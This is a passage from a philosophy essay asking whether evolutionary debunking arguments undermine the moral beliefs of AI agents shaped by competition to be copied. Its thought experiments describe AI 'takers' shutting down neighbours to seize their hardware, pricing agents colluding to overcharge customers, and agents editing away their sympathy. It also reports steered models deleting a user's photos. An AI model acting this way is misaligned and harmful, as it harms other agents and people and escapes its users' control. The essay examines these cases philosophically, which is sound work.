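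Fitness is also relative to rivals. Suppose a lineage and its only rival have 1,000 copies each. The lineage can reach two thirds of the total population by making another 1,000 copies of itself (2,000 of 3,000) or by deleting 500 of its rival's copies (1,000 of 1,500). Someone who thinks survival is good should much prefer the first method, but selection on shares rewards both equally.

### Two lineages that survive

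We can see which values the reply would support by comparing two hypothetical lineages in separate markets, each starting with 100 copies. Members of the first, the traders, believe they ought to keep agreements with their neighbours. After some years of trade, the traders number 200 and their neighbours have grown from 100 to 150. Members of the second, the takers, believe that stronger agents are entitled to weaker agents' hardware. They shut down all 100 of their neighbours, run copies of themselves on the machines, and also end up with 200.

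Each lineage's belief helped it double. If the premise is that a lineage's own survival is good, it supports both beliefs equally. It would also support the values of agents that value power, and those agents might outgrow both lineages.

A realist can say instead that *everyone's* survival is good. This premise distinguishes the two lineages, since the traders' conduct raised the number of agents in their market from 200 to 350, while the takers' conduct left the number in theirs at 200 and ended 100 agents along the way. It is more plausible, but it no longer fits the other half of the reply, because selection favours beliefs that help their holders survive, and it favoured the traders and the takers equally. The correlation Enoch needs would hold only where agents mostly gain by helping others survive. That might be common enough for the rough agreement he wants, but whether it is depends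 on how the competition works rather than on whether survival is good.

Ip makes a related objection about humans. Enoch thinks that the goodness of survival coheres with many other normative truths, and Ip considers two meanings of "coheres". If it means only "is consistent with", then the goodness of survival coheres with the belief that pain is good and also with the belief that it is bad. If it means that the claims support each other, Ip thinks the goodness of survival still coheres with falsehoods, such as that it is right to help your kin but not strangers, or right to kill people who can't contribute to society. Enoch would then have to count these beliefs as justified.

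This seems too quick, because Enoch expects some evolved beliefs to be false and expects reasoning to correct them. If survival is good, strangers' survival is presumably good too, and someone who always refuses to help strangers may come to see the refusal as arbitrary. The takers could likewise ask why their own survival should matter and their neighbours' should not, and find no good answer. But takers that never asked would grow faster than those that did, so the correction might not spread.

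Even a premise about everyone's survival leaves out how well anyone lives. If the takers had kept their neighbours running but forced them to work in misery, the neighbours would all have survived. Chickens are the most numerous birds on Earth because people farm them, but their numbers don't show that they live well. The reply helps even less with beliefs about wild animals or humans whose survival makes no difference to which agents spread, since competition doesn't tend to make those beliefs true.

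If Enoch's reply worked for AI descendants, it would vindicate some modest beliefs, such as the belief that an agent has some reason to protect its power supply or to stay on good terms with partners it depends on. Other reasons could outweigh these. The reply would give the traders some support for keeping agreements that help them survive, but little for their belief that they should keep an agreement when nobody's survival is at stake. It would vindicate the takers' belief that hardware is worth having, but not their belief that they are entitled to other agents' hardware.

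### Reasons to survive

Jeff Behrends criticised Enoch's third-factor reply but proposed another survival-based reply with a similar structure. Lutz cites it as an effort to explain the reliability of moral beliefs without begging the question. Behrends reverses the debunker's complaint by arguing that, if realism is correct, it would be remarkable for our normative judgements and the normative facts *not* to be significantly aligned.

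Behrends's version concerns our reasons to survive. We can argue that agents have such reasons without first assuming that survival is good, because survival is a means to almost anything else. An agent that has reason to cure a disease or repay a debt usually has reason to survive until it has done so. So most agents will have some reason to survive, whatever the moral truths turn out to be.

This kind of argument suits copyable agents better than the claim that survival is good does. It implies that an instance has reason to keep running while it has work that no other copy could do equally well, and may have no such reason afterwards. If so, agents that stop when their work is finished are not making a mistake.

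But reasons of this kind are much the same for everyone. The traders need to survive to keep their agreements, and the takers need to survive too, even if what they really have reason to do is give the hardware back. Like the agents that want happiness and paperclips, agents with opposite goals can agree about the means for a very long time. An argument from means can show that evolved beliefs about self-preservation are often true, but it can't show which agents should be using the resources they have preserved.

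### What an explanation would achieve

Suppose that some third factor does explain why the traders' moral beliefs are mostly true. Lutz thinks this would answer Enoch's challenge, but that the challenge was about the wrong thing, because a demand to explain a correlation isn't directly about whether anyone *knows* a moral truth. It resembles the familiar demand that realists explain why two acts that are alike in every natural respect can't differ morally, which isn't directly about knowledge either. Both are complaints that realism leaves something unexplained, and realists can answer both by saying that natural facts make the moral facts what they are.

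A person can know something about a subject even if most of their beliefs about it are false. Lutz points out that someone who believes a huge number of conspiracy theories about the Kennedy assassination can still know that Kennedy was shot. Similarly, the takers could be wrong about nearly everything they owe their neighbours and still know that pain is bad. Conversely, most of the traders' beliefs could be true without being knowledge.

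Lutz illustrates the second possibility with Connie. A stage hypnotist has made her believe, whenever she hears a bell, that methane is a compound of carbon and hydrogen. The hypnotist picked the claim at random and thinks it is false. But methane couldn't have been anything else, so responding to the bell this way never gives Connie a false belief. Her belief is safe and sensitive, but it seems to be true only by accident. Lutz's explanation is that the make-up of methane has nothing to do with why she believes it.

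Lutz therefore proposes a stricter condition. A person knows something without inferring it from other beliefs only if the fact itself directly explains the experiences or intuitions behind the belief. A third-factor reply supplies only an indirect connection, in which something else explains both the fact and the belief. If Lutz is right, the traders wouldn't know by intuition alone that they ought to keep their agreements, even if Enoch's explanation succeeded completely.

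Connie's case doesn't quite establish this, because the hypnotist's random choice isn't a third factor. Nothing connects her belief to the chemistry even indirectly. Mario's case is closer to what Enoch has in mind. The pill that gave Mario his belief also made it true, so it is much less obvious that he is right only by accident. Someone who thinks Mario knows who won the World Cup has reason to reject Lutz's condition.

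The condition also leaves room for knowledge by inference. An AI descendant with good lineage records might find that its belief in keeping agreements spread because it helped everyone involved to survive, and conclude that the belief is probably at least partly true. But to draw this conclusion, it would already have to know that survival is good. Enoch says this claim is hard to deny. Lenman replies that creatures with our evolutionary history would find it hard to deny whether or not it was true. The same would apply to agents whose ancestors had to compete to be copied.

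## Could the goodness of pleasure and the badness of pain rescue them?

Someone who doubts that survival is good in itself may have no doubt at all that pain is bad. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, bases a reply to Street on claims about pleasure and pain. Enoch has to assume that survival is good, but Skarsaune argues that realists can answer Street whether or not his own claim is true. The claim is:

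P: Pleasure is usually good and pain is usually bad.

Skarsaune means good or bad *for the one who feels it*. If something would give you pleasure, that is a reason for you to bring it about, and if it would hurt, that is a reason for you to prevent it. "Usually" allows for rare exceptions. The argument then goes by cases:

1. If P is true, selection has tended to push our values towards the truth.
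2. If P is false, many or most of our evaluative beliefs are false anyway.
3. Either way, Street's dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about.

Ancestors who took pleasure in nourishing food, sex, their children's welfare and their standing in the group pursued these things harder and left more offspring. People also tend to judge that what they enjoy is good, so selection shaped many of our values by shaping what we enjoy. If pleasure is good for whoever feels it, the things we enjoy are good for us because we enjoy them, and our beliefs that they are good tend to be right.

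If P is false, we are wrong to think that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, that surgery is better with an anaesthetic, or that people who love opera have more reason to go than people who hate it. Beliefs like these make up much of what we think about value. Skarsaune replies that in that case Street's sceptical conclusion about human values is correct, and "it is not an objection to a map that it fits the terrain".

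This is not a tracking account, because selection doesn't lead anyone to detect a truth that already held. Imagine a species that gets no pleasure from sugar until selection makes sugar delicious. The change leads its members to believe that eating sugar is good, and if P is true, it also makes eating sugar good for them. If P is true and selection had made bark delicious instead, they would have believed, correctly, that eating bark was good. Skarsaune calls this match between belief and value a "pre-established harmony". Selection determines which things are pleasant, but the goodness of pleasure is supposed to be an independent truth.

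Skarsaune doesn't claim that all our evolved values came about in this way. Street also mentions tendencies to repay people in kind, to admire altruism and to treat outsiders worse. Skarsaune allows that influences like these may have led us away from the truth, but he thinks they are weak because people can reject the resulting values. Christian ethics rejects repaying ill with ill, Nietzsche rejected admiring altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject mistreating outsiders. But hardly anyone can stop thinking starving is bad. So he thinks selection has influenced us most where P makes its influence reliable. He admits that this part of the argument is less conclusive than the rest.

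### Street's objection about pain

Street anticipated an appeal to pain. She asks realists whether a sensation counts as pain only if the creature feeling it unreflectively takes it as a reason to do whatever would stop it.

Suppose realists say that the sensation of pain is bad whether or not the person feeling it dislikes it. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg whose medication makes him enjoy the sensation and want more of it. These realists would have to say that the sensation still gives him a reason to stop it, which is hard to believe. They would also face the Darwinian dilemma again. Creatures that enjoyed the feeling of breaking a bone would have left few descendants, which explains why we dislike it without assuming that it is bad.

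Street thinks realists give up their position if they accept that pain is bad partly because of the sufferer's own attitude towards it. She defines realism as the view that some evaluative truths are independent of *all* our evaluative attitudes.

Skarsaune replies that Street fails to distinguish four states: disliking a sensation, feeling an urge to stop it, believing there is a reason to stop it, and believing it is bad. Pain can't require either belief, because animals without concepts can feel pain. It probably does require dislike, but leading realists never said that value was independent of what we like and dislike. Derek Parfit thought that disliking a sensation is part of what makes it painful, and Thomas Nagel thought that pain involves an involuntary aversion. Skarsaune takes realism about pain to mean that anyone in pain who judges "this pain isn't bad" is normally mistaken.

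This seems to describe correctly what realists believe, and it also deals with the case of the patient, who isn't in pain if he enjoys the sensation. Street can still ask how anyone could know P, because the link between disliking a sensation and its being bad is supposed to hold regardless of what anyone thinks.

### Would AI descendants feel anything?

Skarsaune can assume that humans feel pleasure and pain, that these feelings shape what humans value, and that selection worked through them. The argument applies to AI descendants only if all three are also true of them.

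Researchers have found states in current models that behave somewhat like feelings. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) reports a pattern of internal activity in 25 models that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, other negative emotions and injuries that don't hurt. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) imposed a negative state on a model by adding such a pattern to its activity, a method called steering, without telling the model what the change did. When given a tool to remove the state, the model regularly used it, and did so more often when the steering was stronger. It made no special effort to give itself a positive state.

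In Skarsaune's terms, this is some evidence of a push to end a state but much weaker evidence of felt dislike. Berg and Kaiser say it remains unclear whether the model experiences anything. Batat (2026), in *Is AI Conscious, and Can It Feel Pain?*, argues that the pain pattern is only a concept models absorbed from human writing. Sandle (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence conscious?*, reports that Nagel, one of Skarsaune's examples of a realist about pain, dismisses the possibility of conscious chatbots. But Berg (2025), in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, argues that dismissing the possibility that the most advanced models are conscious is no longer tenable.

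Even if some early agents have feelings, their descendants might lose them. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) suggests that pleasure and pain may not be the best way to motivate a complex artificial agent. An explicit list of goals and their importance might work better. He also raises the more radical possibility that competition produces workers that aren't conscious at all. Like McGinn's zombies, unfeeling agents might spread because they were cheaper to run. With an advantage of 1 per cent per generation, they would grow from 1 per cent of the population to a majority in 462 generations.

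In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) expect agents to keep something like moods. Frustration signals to a person that an approach isn't working, and an agent on a long task needs a similar signal to decide whether to persist, try something else or give up. Models also learn from human writing, in which success and failure nearly always come with emotion. But these are only reasons to expect states that function like moods. An agent could have a useful frustration signal and feel nothing, so Bostrom's worry about consciousness remains.

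### From feelings to values

Berg and Kaiser also tested whether such states affect later choices. A model wrote about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then had it reprocess the same text while they steered it towards a positive or negative state during the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone. In five of the seven models, more positive steering made the model more likely to choose that zone, although the text was the same.

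In the one family of models whose training they traced, this link was nearly absent at first and emerged mainly when developers trained the model to prefer some answers to others. This suggests that developers or competition could strengthen or weaken the link. But a model can choose a zone without believing that the zone is good, and Skarsaune treats the step from enjoying something to valuing it as a further fact about humans.

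AI descendants might skip that step. Skarsaune suggests that evolution used pleasure because it was an efficient way to store information about fitness in genes. Software can inherit whole judgements, so a developer could train an agent to believe that agreements are binding without making it enjoy keeping them, and it might even hate doing so. The truth of P would then not help to make the belief true.

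### Would competition work through feelings?

Bostrom thinks the owners of conscious digital workers would give them whatever feelings made them most productive. He hopes this might be "joyful eagerness", but it could also be an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. Either way, competition would shape the workers through their feelings, as Skarsaune's argument requires. If P is true, an anxious agent is right to believe that mistakes are bad for it, because each one hurts. The argument can therefore vindicate the beliefs of agents whose lives are miserable.

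However, owners could also separate pleasure from whatever the agent is doing. *AI Wellbeing* (Ren et al., 2026) introduces "euphorics", inputs that make models behave as though they were better off, without reducing their abilities. Suppose a firm gives its agents a euphoric whenever they file reports, and they really do enjoy it. If the agents came to believe that filing reports is good for them, they would be mistaken, because they enjoy the euphoric and would enjoy it just as much if they filed nothing.

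The pain pattern doesn't yet do what pain does for animals. When Tagliabue and colleagues steered models with it, the larger ones often chose to delete a user's photos, and sometimes their own weights (the numbers that store what they have learned), even when this brought no relief. The researchers think the steering disrupted the models' normal avoidance of harm more than it made them try to escape. An animal whose pain made it seek out injuries would leave few descendants, so pain of that kind could hardly have evolved as a way for animals to learn what to avoid.

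Street notes that conscious experience may be a by-product of the information processing that selection favoured. That possibility doesn't affect her argument, which is about the content of our values. It needn't undermine Skarsaune's either, as long as pleasant feelings keep accompanying the processing that makes us pursue things. But if feelings have no effects of their own, competition between AI agents can't preserve that link. A redesign could leave an agent pursuing the same things and selling just as well while it enjoyed them less, or not at all.

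### Good for whom?

Even if all three conditions hold, the argument supports much less than a defender of cooperative values would want, because P is about what is good for the subject. If the traders of the previous section enjoy keeping agreements and the takers enjoy seizing their neighbours' hardware, P implies that both lineages are right that their way of life is good for them. If shutting down hurts the neighbours, P gives them a reason to prevent it but gives the takers no such reason.

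Later in the paper, Skarsaune discusses whether pleasure and pain give reasons to everyone, but only in the case where P is false. He argues that if a pleasure isn't good even for the person who enjoys it, it is hard to see how it could be good "full stop", in a way that gives other people a reason to bring it about. Our beliefs that we shouldn't torture people and that army cooks should try to make the food tasty would then tend to be false too. This shows that concern for other people's pleasure and pain depends on P, but not that P is enough to support it, since an egoist can accept that your pain is bad for you and deny that it gives anyone else a reason to act.

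A realist could add a second principle, that everyone has a reason to prevent anyone's pain. But competition doesn't tend to make agents' beliefs agree with this principle. It makes an agent value what *it* enjoys, and care about what others enjoy only when caring helps the agent spread. If the principle is true, agents that ignore the suffering of wild animals are wrong, however well they compete.

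Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines moral views that favour oneself or one's own group, but not the principle of universal benevolence, which gives everyone's good equal weight. Kahane replies in *Evolution and Impartiality* that an argument strong enough to undermine partiality would also undermine the belief that suffering is bad. Universal benevolence would then still require agents to promote everyone's good, but they would no longer have a reason to count relief from suffering as part of it.

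Selection can produce sympathy, which makes one agent enjoy another's welfare. Skarsaune's list of evolved pleasures includes parents' pleasure in the welfare of their children. But P supports looking after a child only because the parent enjoys it. A loving parent would refuse a pill that made them delight in their child's misery, and P by itself gives them no reason to refuse. Software agents might face a similar choice, since an agent that can edit itself could remove its sympathy when helping took too many resources.

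The argument also leaves out the values that matter most here. Skarsaune counts reciprocity and the admiration of altruism among the weaker influences that may have led humans astray. His argument can allow for this because so many human values are about food, health and happiness. Among AI descendants, competition might most strongly shape beliefs about agreements, since keeping agreements earns repeat business. If so, selection would have its strongest influence where P gives no assurance that it leads towards the truth.

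### Agents that enjoy their work, and agents that feel nothing

Suppose a firm uses agents to check invoices and copies the ones that check the most. Agents that enjoy the work get more of it done. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's book, notes that AI workers might be much like slaves and that they "may be selected for liking this". After many generations, all the firm's agents love checking invoices. They believe the work is good for them, that accurate accounts matter in themselves, and that they owe their customers honest work.

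A rival firm has agents that behave in exactly the same way and make the same judgements, but feel nothing.

| What the agents believe | What P supports if they enjoy the work | What P supports if they feel nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices is good for me | Usually true | No support |
| Making an error is bad for me | True if errors distress them | No support |
| Accurate accounts matter even if nobody enjoys them | No support | No support |
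| I owe customers honest work even when I would hate it | No support | No support |

The argument gives some support to the values of agents that enjoy their work, but it would give just as much if the firm had bred them to love forging invoices. Their enjoyment also doesn't show that the firm was right to breed them for it. Bostrom points out that a world of constantly contented workers might still be deeply objectionable on other grounds. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* lists tedious tasks among the things that make models behave as though they were worse off, which is some evidence that present models are unlike these agents.

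For the unfeeling agents, both halves of Skarsaune's argument fail. Even if P is true of every creature that feels, competition would not have pushed these agents' values towards the truth, because they enjoy nothing. If P is false, humans are wrong about aspirin and anaesthetics, but it doesn't follow that the agents are wrong about accounts and contracts. So a realist can't say that most of the agents' beliefs would be false anyway, and Street's dilemma applies to them in full. The two firms' agents behave identically, so a customer couldn't tell from their conduct which firm's agents Skarsaune's argument covers.

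A realist could try to include the unfeeling agents by replacing pleasure with desire, so that whatever an agent wants is usually good for it. Jhaveri and colleagues cite an argument by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini that AI systems might have wellbeing without being conscious. If getting what they want is enough for wellbeing, the unfeeling agents could be right that checking invoices is good for them. In the same sense, an agent that wanted only paperclips would be right that paperclips are good for it. But none of these agents would have any more reason than before to think that it owes its customers honest work.

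## Could cooperation connect surviving values with true ones?

Even if survival is good and pain is bad, that gives little reason to believe that agents owe one another anything. Some philosophers who resist debunking arguments start with cooperation instead. Competition often favours agents that cooperate. If cooperation is good, or if morality is about what makes cooperation work, competition may also favour agents with true moral beliefs.

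### Cooperation and well-being

Brosnan (2011), in *Do the evolutionary origins of our moral beliefs undermine moral knowledge?*, argues that natural selection could track moral facts, though imperfectly. People who believe that cooperation is good are more likely to cooperate. Cooperation tends to promote well-being, and Brosnan proposes that whatever promotes well-being is good. Selection can then favour the belief because of the behaviour it produces, as Street says, and the belief will still tend to be true.

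Brosnan claims only that Darwinian considerations give us no reason to doubt that we have moral knowledge and some reason to think we might. Mogensen notes that this treats the issue as one about knowledge, although the debunkers' challenge is more naturally about justification. Even if an AI descendant's belief were of a kind that is usually true, the agent might still need some reason to think so once it had read its lineage records.

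Well-being is a better starting point than survival. If the traders and takers have well-being, the traders' agreements presumably left both sides better off, while the takers gained by shutting down 100 neighbours. Brosnan's premise therefore counts against the takers' belief, whereas the survival of their lineage did not.

The premise requires that somebody have well-being, but it need not be the cooperating agents. Suppose two unfeeling agents keep an agreement to share ambulance data, and patients reach hospital sooner as a result. The agents are then right to think they should keep the agreement, because it helps the patients. Skarsaune's argument could not support that belief. But if the agents only swap computing time so that each can run more copies of itself, and nobody capable of well-being benefits, Brosnan's reply doesn't support the belief that they should keep the agreement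 either.

The weak point is the claim that cooperation promotes well-being, because selection favours cooperation that benefits the cooperators. Suppose pricing agents at two rival shops agree to keep prices high. The agreement earns each shop £3 million a year and costs their customers £8 million. The shops will copy agents that keep such agreements, and those agents may come to believe that they ought to keep them. If a pound matters equally to everyone, the belief is false. Brosnan allows for mistakes of this kind. How common they are will depend on whether the people who lose money can respond, for instance by shopping elsewhere or complaining to a regulator.

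### Rights and the ability to think about them

Erik Wielenberg's *Robust Ethics* (2014) applies the third-factor form to rights, in an argument that Suikkanen (2016) sets out in *Wielenberg, Erik. Robust Ethics*. Creatures that believe they have rights against killing and torture are more motivated to resist, so they suffer fewer attacks and survive more often. They then extend these rights to others who seem to share their nature, because treating like cases alike is a useful principle. Understanding what a right is takes sophisticated cognitive faculties, and Wielenberg thinks those faculties give a creature rights. Any creature that can believe in rights therefore has some rights.

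*Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, a critical essay from Moral Apologetics, describes certain faculties as necessary for believing that one has rights and sufficient for having them. If both claims are true, they hold whether selection worked on genes or on software, so a trading agent that believed it had rights would be correct, and so would its copies.

Both halves are less secure for software. A language model can write fluently about rights because it learned from human writing about them. If it can do this without the faculties Wielenberg has in mind, either it doesn't believe what it writes or the belief doesn't require those faculties. As for the second half, Suikkanen suggests that we may have rights because we are sentient, or because we can make plans. Which of these it is hardly matters for most adult humans, who can feel, plan and think about rights. But an unfeeling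 agent might plan expertly and argue eloquently for its rights, and if rights come from sentience, it would be wrong to think it had any.

Even if the link holds, it shows only that an agent has some rights. The takers can think about rights, so they would have some, but not necessarily a right to their neighbours' hardware. Their neighbours can presumably think about rights too, so they would also have some. If those include a right to go on running, the takers violated it 100 times. They still came out ahead because competition selected for defending themselves but not for treating like cases alike. Competition could also remove a true belief. Agents that stop when their work is done, and see no harm in stopping, may have a right to continue that they no longer recognise.

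The Moral Apologetics essay objects that Wielenberg relies on wide agreement about where rights come from, which may be part of the illusion evolution gave us. It adds that reason may be only a useful tool, like an opposable thumb, and that it is then hard to see how having it could make anyone valuable. The thumb comparison isn't persuasive, since pain is also a useful tool and still matters in itself. The doubt about agreement is more serious, because sophisticated minds would probably like the idea that sophistication gives them special rights, whether or not it was true.

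Suikkanen also doubts that the reply extends to other moral concepts. Being able to think about what is good doesn't seem to make anything good. Similarly, being able to understand an agreement doesn't make it wrong to break one. Wielenberg's link therefore offers little help with the values that competition between AI agents is most likely to shape.

### Morality as what makes cooperation work

Street challenges naturalists to say which natural facts our ancestors tracked and how tracking them helped anyone reproduce. Sterelny and Fraser answer both questions in *Evolution and Moral Realism* (2017), arguing that moral facts are facts about cooperation and the practices that support or undermine it. On their view, a moral principle is true if it belongs to a near-optimal set of norms, one that would produce large gains from cooperation and share them fairly enough to keep almost everyone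 cooperating. Their view is a form of realism because whether a norm belongs to such a set doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

Knowing such facts could well have been useful. People choose partners with good reputations, and the most reliable way to get one is often to deserve it. Someone who can tell which norms sustain cooperation will also choose better partners. As social life became more complex, people could no longer settle questions about property or the division of labour case by case, so they came to rely on shared rules and to resent anyone who broke them.

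On this view, a market could favour true moral beliefs even without a human breeder with good moral judgement. Suppose agents follow a norm of never reporting a partner's mistakes. This keeps the peace between old partners, but once the market depends on public ratings, it protects cheats and drives honest agents away. An agent that sees the problem and starts reporting honestly may attract reliable partners, and they may all do well together. If Sterelny and Fraser are right, that agent has corrected a false moral belief, and it leaves more copies *because* its new belief is true.

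They compare moral thinking to ancient astronomy. Ancient sailors were badly wrong about what the Sun and planets were, but they could recognise particular stars and steer by them. If the relation between day length and the seasons had been different, people would have noticed. Beliefs about witches didn't respond to the world in this way. Burning supposed witches never prevented a crop failure, and if persecution did anything to unite a community, any other excuse for persecution would have worked just as well.

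Sterelny and Fraser think some moral beliefs resemble the useful part of ancient astronomy. People came to accept that cruelty is wrong partly because a rule against cruelty helps them cooperate. If cooperation had required wide support for cruel punishments, they conjecture, people would have thought differently about cruelty. They mean this to show that our beliefs respond to the moral facts, but it also shows how much those facts could vary. If a market of AI agents worked best when everyone enjoyed the suffering of cheats, enjoying it might be right. Sterelny and Fraser admit that such a world is not so hard to imagine. Many people will think its norms would be useful but bad, and so will doubt that morality is only about cooperation.

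Sterelny and Fraser claim only a partial vindication, because norms also help people to coordinate, and a false norm can do that too. Suppose every agent in a market refuses to deal with unrated agents, and each makes 3 extra copies. If they all dropped the norm, each would make 4, but an agent that drops it alone loses its good standing and makes only 1. Each agent therefore does best by following the norm as long as the others do, even if the norm is false. Sterelny and Fraser also point to the influence of elites, who bend moral opinion in their favour. They suggest that moral thinking may have tracked cooperation better among fairly equal foragers than in the first states.

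Artiga defends tracking without relying on any particular theory of moral facts. Street treats tracking and useful behaviour as rival explanations of our moral beliefs, but Artiga argues that both can be true. For example, crickets have hairs that respond to moving air, and when the air moves as it does near a predator, the cricket flees in the opposite direction. Fleeing helps the cricket survive only because there often is a predator, so a full explanation of how the mechanism evolved has to mention both the fleeing and the predators. Artiga thinks the same could be true of moral beliefs, though he doesn't try to show that it is.

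To use this comparison, a realist has to say what corresponds to the predator. Keeping agreements benefits an agent because its partner will come back or warn others. Seizing hardware benefits the takers because their neighbours can't fight back. If each belief represents whatever made acting on it beneficial, both lineages' beliefs are usually true, but the traders' are about repeat business and the takers' are about their neighbours' weakness. To get a moral truth from the traders' belief and not from the takers', we need something like Sterelny and Fraser's theory. Artiga removes an obstacle to that theory but doesn't provide a substitute for it.

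### Whose sense of "right"?

Street's other objection to naturalism is about how moral words get their meaning. Suppose the traders use "right" for whatever sustains cooperation, while the takers use it for whatever enlarges their lineage. Street thinks no standard independent of everyone's evaluative attitudes could determine which use is better. If so, naturalists haven't kept moral truth independent of attitudes, because which natural facts count as moral depends on our attitudes.

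The philosopher Timothy Williamson replied to Street in *Good as Usual* (2025). According to Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Williamson asks why the two groups can't both be stating truths that don't depend on their minds. Speakers' habits help determine what any word refers to, but that doesn't make the truths we state with it depend on us. Williamson adds that one group's word might pick out a more natural distinction than the other's, as "gold" picks out a more natural kind than "shiny yellow stuff".

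Clarke-Doane agrees with Williamson about this but thinks it doesn't settle what to do. Suppose an agent that has lived among both lineages, and knows everything about both senses of "right", comes across a weak neighbour with useful hardware. It knows that leaving the neighbour alone is right in the traders' sense and seizing the hardware is right in the takers' sense, but it still has to choose. Finding out that one sense is more natural wouldn't help it choose. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from Matti Eklund, in which one community's word "tasty" happens to pick out foods that contain a particular chemical element, yet nobody would conclude that this community had better taste.

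Clarke-Doane's point applies to any view on which moral claims state facts, not just to naturalism. But it limits how much the naturalists' reply could help human observers. We might agree that the surviving agents' beliefs are mostly true in the agents' sense of "right" and still have to decide whether to be guided by them.

### The reply that transfers best

The naturalist reply applies most easily to AI descendants, because anyone can observe whether agents cooperate, and agents without feelings can cooperate as well as any others. It is hard to check whether software has well-being, or the faculties that Wielenberg thinks give rise to rights.

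There is also some reason to expect cooperation. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that AIs that meet the conditions for evolution will face the same pressure to cooperate as living things do. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) simulated a hunter-gatherer society using agents based on language models. Across 20 runs, selfish agents did badly, while agents with a universal or reciprocal morality had the most stable outcomes. But neighbours in a hunter-gatherer society can usually return a favour, so the result may not hold for agents dealing with others who can't.

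The naturalist reply is easy to transfer because it asks so little of the agents, and for the same reason it promises less to anyone outside their arrangements. Here is what each reply's moral premise implies about harming various beings:

| Who suffers the harm | Whatever promotes well-being is good | The faculties for grasping rights give rights | Morality is about what sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
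| A human customer | Bad | Violates rights | Wrong |
| An unfeeling agent that can retaliate | Not bad for that agent | Violates rights, if it has the faculties | Wrong |
| An orphaned baby | Bad | Unsettled | Wrong if the best norms protect babies |
| A wild animal | Bad | Unsettled | Wrong if the best norms protect animals |

Wielenberg's link doesn't settle the last two cases because it makes the faculties sufficient for rights, and a being that lacks them may have rights for another reason. If the faculties were also necessary, the reply would have an ugly consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* warns that if how we may treat a being depends partly on its intellectual attributes, it may be acceptable to treat cognitively disabled people in ways that would be unacceptable for others.

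### Those who cannot repay

Brosnan's premise covers the baby and the wild animal, but competition may still not lead agents to care about either. In the earlier model of deals, keeping an agreement earns 3 extra copies, while breaking it earns 5 but ends all later deals. If the partner is too weak to leave or to warn anyone, the strong agent can break every agreement and earn 5 each time, so it does better by breaking them however many deals lie ahead. Competition would then favour the belief that equals must keep their agreements with each other but the strong need not keep theirs with the weak.

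Sterelny and Fraser see a version of this problem among humans. They grant that elites might prefer unfair arrangements and that some accepted norms are tools of exploitation, but they reply that a fair society is good enough for most people most of the time. That reply is more reassuring where people are roughly equal in strength and nobody can be sure of keeping an advantage. An AI lineage could have a much larger and more lasting advantage over humans than any human elite has had over other people.

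The weak may be able to protect themselves by joining forces. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, draws on Christopher Boehm's work to argue that majority coalitions controlled early human bands and deliberately shaped moral norms for the common good. Similarly, ten weak agents could refuse to deal with a bully, making it lose more than it gained by cheating them. But babies and deer can't join a coalition, and Cofnas thinks the balance of power between factions largely determines which norms prevail.

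Strong agents might also care how their partners treat the weak. Suppose an agent makes two deals in each round, one with an equal and one with a weak agent, and there is always a 90 per cent chance of another round. If it keeps every agreement, it can expect 60 extra copies in all. If it cheats the weak agent every time and its equals don't mind, it can expect 80. But if its equals refuse to deal with it after the first round, it can expect only 53.

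Strong agents might well refuse to work with a partner that cheats anyone who can't resist, because they may be obsolete next year and the partner would then be dangerous to them. They therefore have reason to prefer partners whose commitments are "ballistic", a term Sterelny and Fraser borrow from Daniel Dennett. An agent with a ballistic commitment doesn't recalculate it in each case, so the commitment survives when the other side becomes weak.

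This could protect ageing agents, and perhaps humans who have lost their bargaining power. It does much less for deer, since no trading agent will ever become one, and an agent that is cruel only to deer may be a safe trading partner. Human sympathy doesn't reliably make such distinctions, and some animals benefit from that. Developers can edit software more precisely, and competition could reward them for removing any concern that brings no business.

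Vallstrom's work suggests that such concern might require so little sacrifice that agents could keep it. Human well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each extra unit of resources adds less than the one before, and the rich can give some away with little loss of well-being. However, competition between AI agents rewards having more copies, and twice as much hardware can run about twice as many. Small losses also accumulate. If concern for the weak reduces its holders' copies by 1 per cent in each generation, the share of agents that hold it falls from 99 per cent to below half after 458 generations. If the reduction is 0.1 per cent, this takes 4,593 generations. Concern that requires little sacrifice could therefore last a long time, but it would eventually fade if the competition continued.

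The best answer is that an agent could reason its way to concern for the weak even if competition didn't favour that concern. Suppose Brosnan is right that keeping an agreement with a partner is good because it promotes well-being. That reason applies whether or not the partner can retaliate, so an agent that accepts it has the same kind of reason to care about a deer. The agent can recognise this by treating like cases alike, as Wielenberg thinks humans did. Competition would explain why the agent started with a true belief about its partners, and reasoning would explain how it came to care about the deer. If competition later eliminated agents that reasoned this way, that would not show that they were mistaken.

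This answer depends on what the agent already believed. The deer is a similar case if the agent believed that well-being matters, but not if it believed merely that the well-being *of those who can repay* matters. Competition favors the narrower belief, which leads the agent to help whenever helping benefits it and never when helping would leave it worse off. So the agent needs some other reason to think that the ability to repay is morally irrelevant. Most people find its irrelevance obvious, but a debunker will ask why the agent should.

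De Lazari-Radek and Singer would see an advantage here, since they argue that universal benevolence escapes debunking because natural selection doesn't explain why anyone believes in it. By the same reasoning, if caring about deer leaves an agent with fewer copies, competition doesn't explain why the agent cares about them, so learning about the competition gives it no reason to stop. Cofnas replies that all evolutionary explanations of moral beliefs are speculative accounts of how the beliefs could have arisen. If such accounts can't debunk a belief, Street's argument fails too. If they can, a debunker needs only one plausible account of how people came to believe in universal benevolence, and Cofnas offers one.

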